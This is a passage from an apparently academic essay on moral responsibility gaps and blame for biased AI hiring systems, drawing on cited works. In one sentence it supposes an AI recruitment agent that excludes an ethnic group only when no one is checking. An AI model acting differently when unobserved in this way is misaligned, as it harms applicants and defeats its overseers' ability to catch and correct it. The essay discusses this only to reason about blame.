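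A company could make sure someone answers for a machine's unfairness by naming that person in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for autonomous military robots. A head of recruitment could do the same for a hiring program, and would then have a strong reason to test it. But accepting responsibility in advance can't make someone guilty of a failure they couldn't prevent, and a company might choose a junior employee for the role.

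Blame can also be shared. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the responsibility gap is the old problem of many hands, in which a large group produces a result that no single member controls. If a supplier sells poor data, an engineer skips a test and a buyer ignores a warning, each has made a fairly small mistake, but the company may deserve serious blame for having no one whose job was to catch such mistakes. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) similarly concludes that the problem comes from how people think about responsibility, not from advanced technology.

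A last reply is that some gaps are acceptable. People already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. Matthias himself gives the example of a technician on Earth who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, and society bears the cost. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* notes the suspicion that some supposed gaps are just accidents like this. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts fatalists, who think the gap can't be closed, with deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with the remaining uncertainty. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* questions the common assumption that machines that can't be responsible themselves threaten the practice of holding people responsible.

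In hiring, the reply works best for isolated errors. One strange rejection by a well-tested program may be an accident, but a company can hardly call it an accident if its program rejects an entire ethnic group for a year and nobody counts the rejections.

### Could an AI agent deserve blame?

Some philosophers argue that AI systems themselves can deserve blame. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) describe a taxi driver who cares only about profit. He runs over a man lying in a dark, narrow lane because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. He doesn't hate the man but is completely indifferent to him. Altehenger and colleagues argue that some AI systems can show the same lack of good will, and that this is enough to justify one kind of blame.

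Altehenger and Menges have a fairly thin kind of blame in mind, which consists of judging the agent negatively and disapproving of what it did, without resentment. An agent can be blameworthy in this sense without deserving punishment or having to explain itself. They argue that blaming AI systems can still be useful, since it lets people protest, show which values they hold and start a conversation about what went wrong. But usefulness doesn't make blame fitting, just as wanting to please a host doesn't make the host's joke funny, so it matters whether the system really lacks good will.

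A program that only scores résumés is a poor target for blame, because it has no evident goals to put ahead of the applicants' interests. An AI agent that runs a whole recruitment campaign might be a better target, particularly if it learned that excluding a group saved time and excluded that group only when no one was checking.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that moral responsibility requires moral thinking as well as free will. It defines free will as the capacity to act intentionally, choose between alternatives and control the resulting actions. An AI system could have all this and still not be morally responsible. Most animals choose what to do but largely lack the ability to think morally. AI systems with free will may eventually become candidates for responsibility, in part because developers are trying to build systems that can reason about ethics.

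*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that digital systems are not suitable candidates for moral agency, and that designing one so that people mistake it for a moral agent is itself a moral choice. If people treat a system as a moral agent, officials might leave it to the system to explain decisions that the organization should explain. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) is more open to holding AI agents accountable. For agents that could do significant harm, it recommends ways for the state and third parties to hold accountable either the agent or an associated party, such as its owner.

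These views conflict less than they seem to. A regulator can shut down an AI agent without thinking it deserves to suffer, and someone can call an agent's behavior ruthless and still hold its owner liable.

### When less blame is fitting but costly

The main argument for blaming machines less is that ill will deserves resentment, and current hiring programs have no ill will. Even if Altehenger and colleagues are right about more advanced systems, the thin blame they defend is milder than the blame a hateful manager deserves.

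This argument supports distinguishing cases with ill will from cases without it, which is different from distinguishing humans from machines. Bigman and colleagues' participants attributed more prejudice to a human than to an algorithm that produced the same pattern of ratings. Suspecting the human of prejudice may be reasonable if prejudice often causes such patterns, but the pattern alone doesn't prove it. A manager who unknowingly applied biased criteria would be blamed for an attitude they never had. Observers who want to be fair should find out what the manager knew and intended before blaming them more than a machine.

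The opposing argument is that blaming machines less does harm. Outrage pressures organizations, so if a biased algorithm provokes less of it, employers have less reason to fix the bias and perhaps a reason to replace managers with software. The law could make this worse. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that if liability depended mainly on who was culpable, designers and operators could avoid it by pointing to an agent's autonomy, and operators might even benefit from failing to control their own systems.

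The size of this downside is uncertain, since Akay and colleagues found no clear difference in people's willingness to act against discrimination by AI and by humans. Even a large downside would be a reason to look harder at the people responsible for the algorithm, but it would not show that the algorithm itself deserves blame.

Both arguments can therefore be right. Suppose a prejudiced manager deserves 80 points of blame and the company deserves 40 for poor supervision. The company then replaces the manager with an algorithm, which deserves none, and ignores an audit showing that the algorithm excludes the same group. If observers give the algorithm no blame and the company still 40 points, they are right about the algorithm but too lenient towards the company, which might deserve 90 because it now makes the decisions and has seen the evidence. The total should still be lower than the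 original 120, because nobody acted out of hatred.

Blame doesn't always pass to the company. In Shank and DeSanti's research, a moral violation made people judge the AI more harshly, but not the organization behind it. But *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites a study in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, and expected developers to pay more. Disparate impact law can also make an employer liable without proof of prejudice, though liability is not the same as blame.

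How much blame the company deserves depends on its own conduct, such as whether it tested the program, who had the authority to stop it and how it responded to complaints. If it took every reasonable precaution and withdrew the program at the first sign of bias, it may deserve very little blame. But it would still owe the rejected applicants an explanation and a fair review of their applications.
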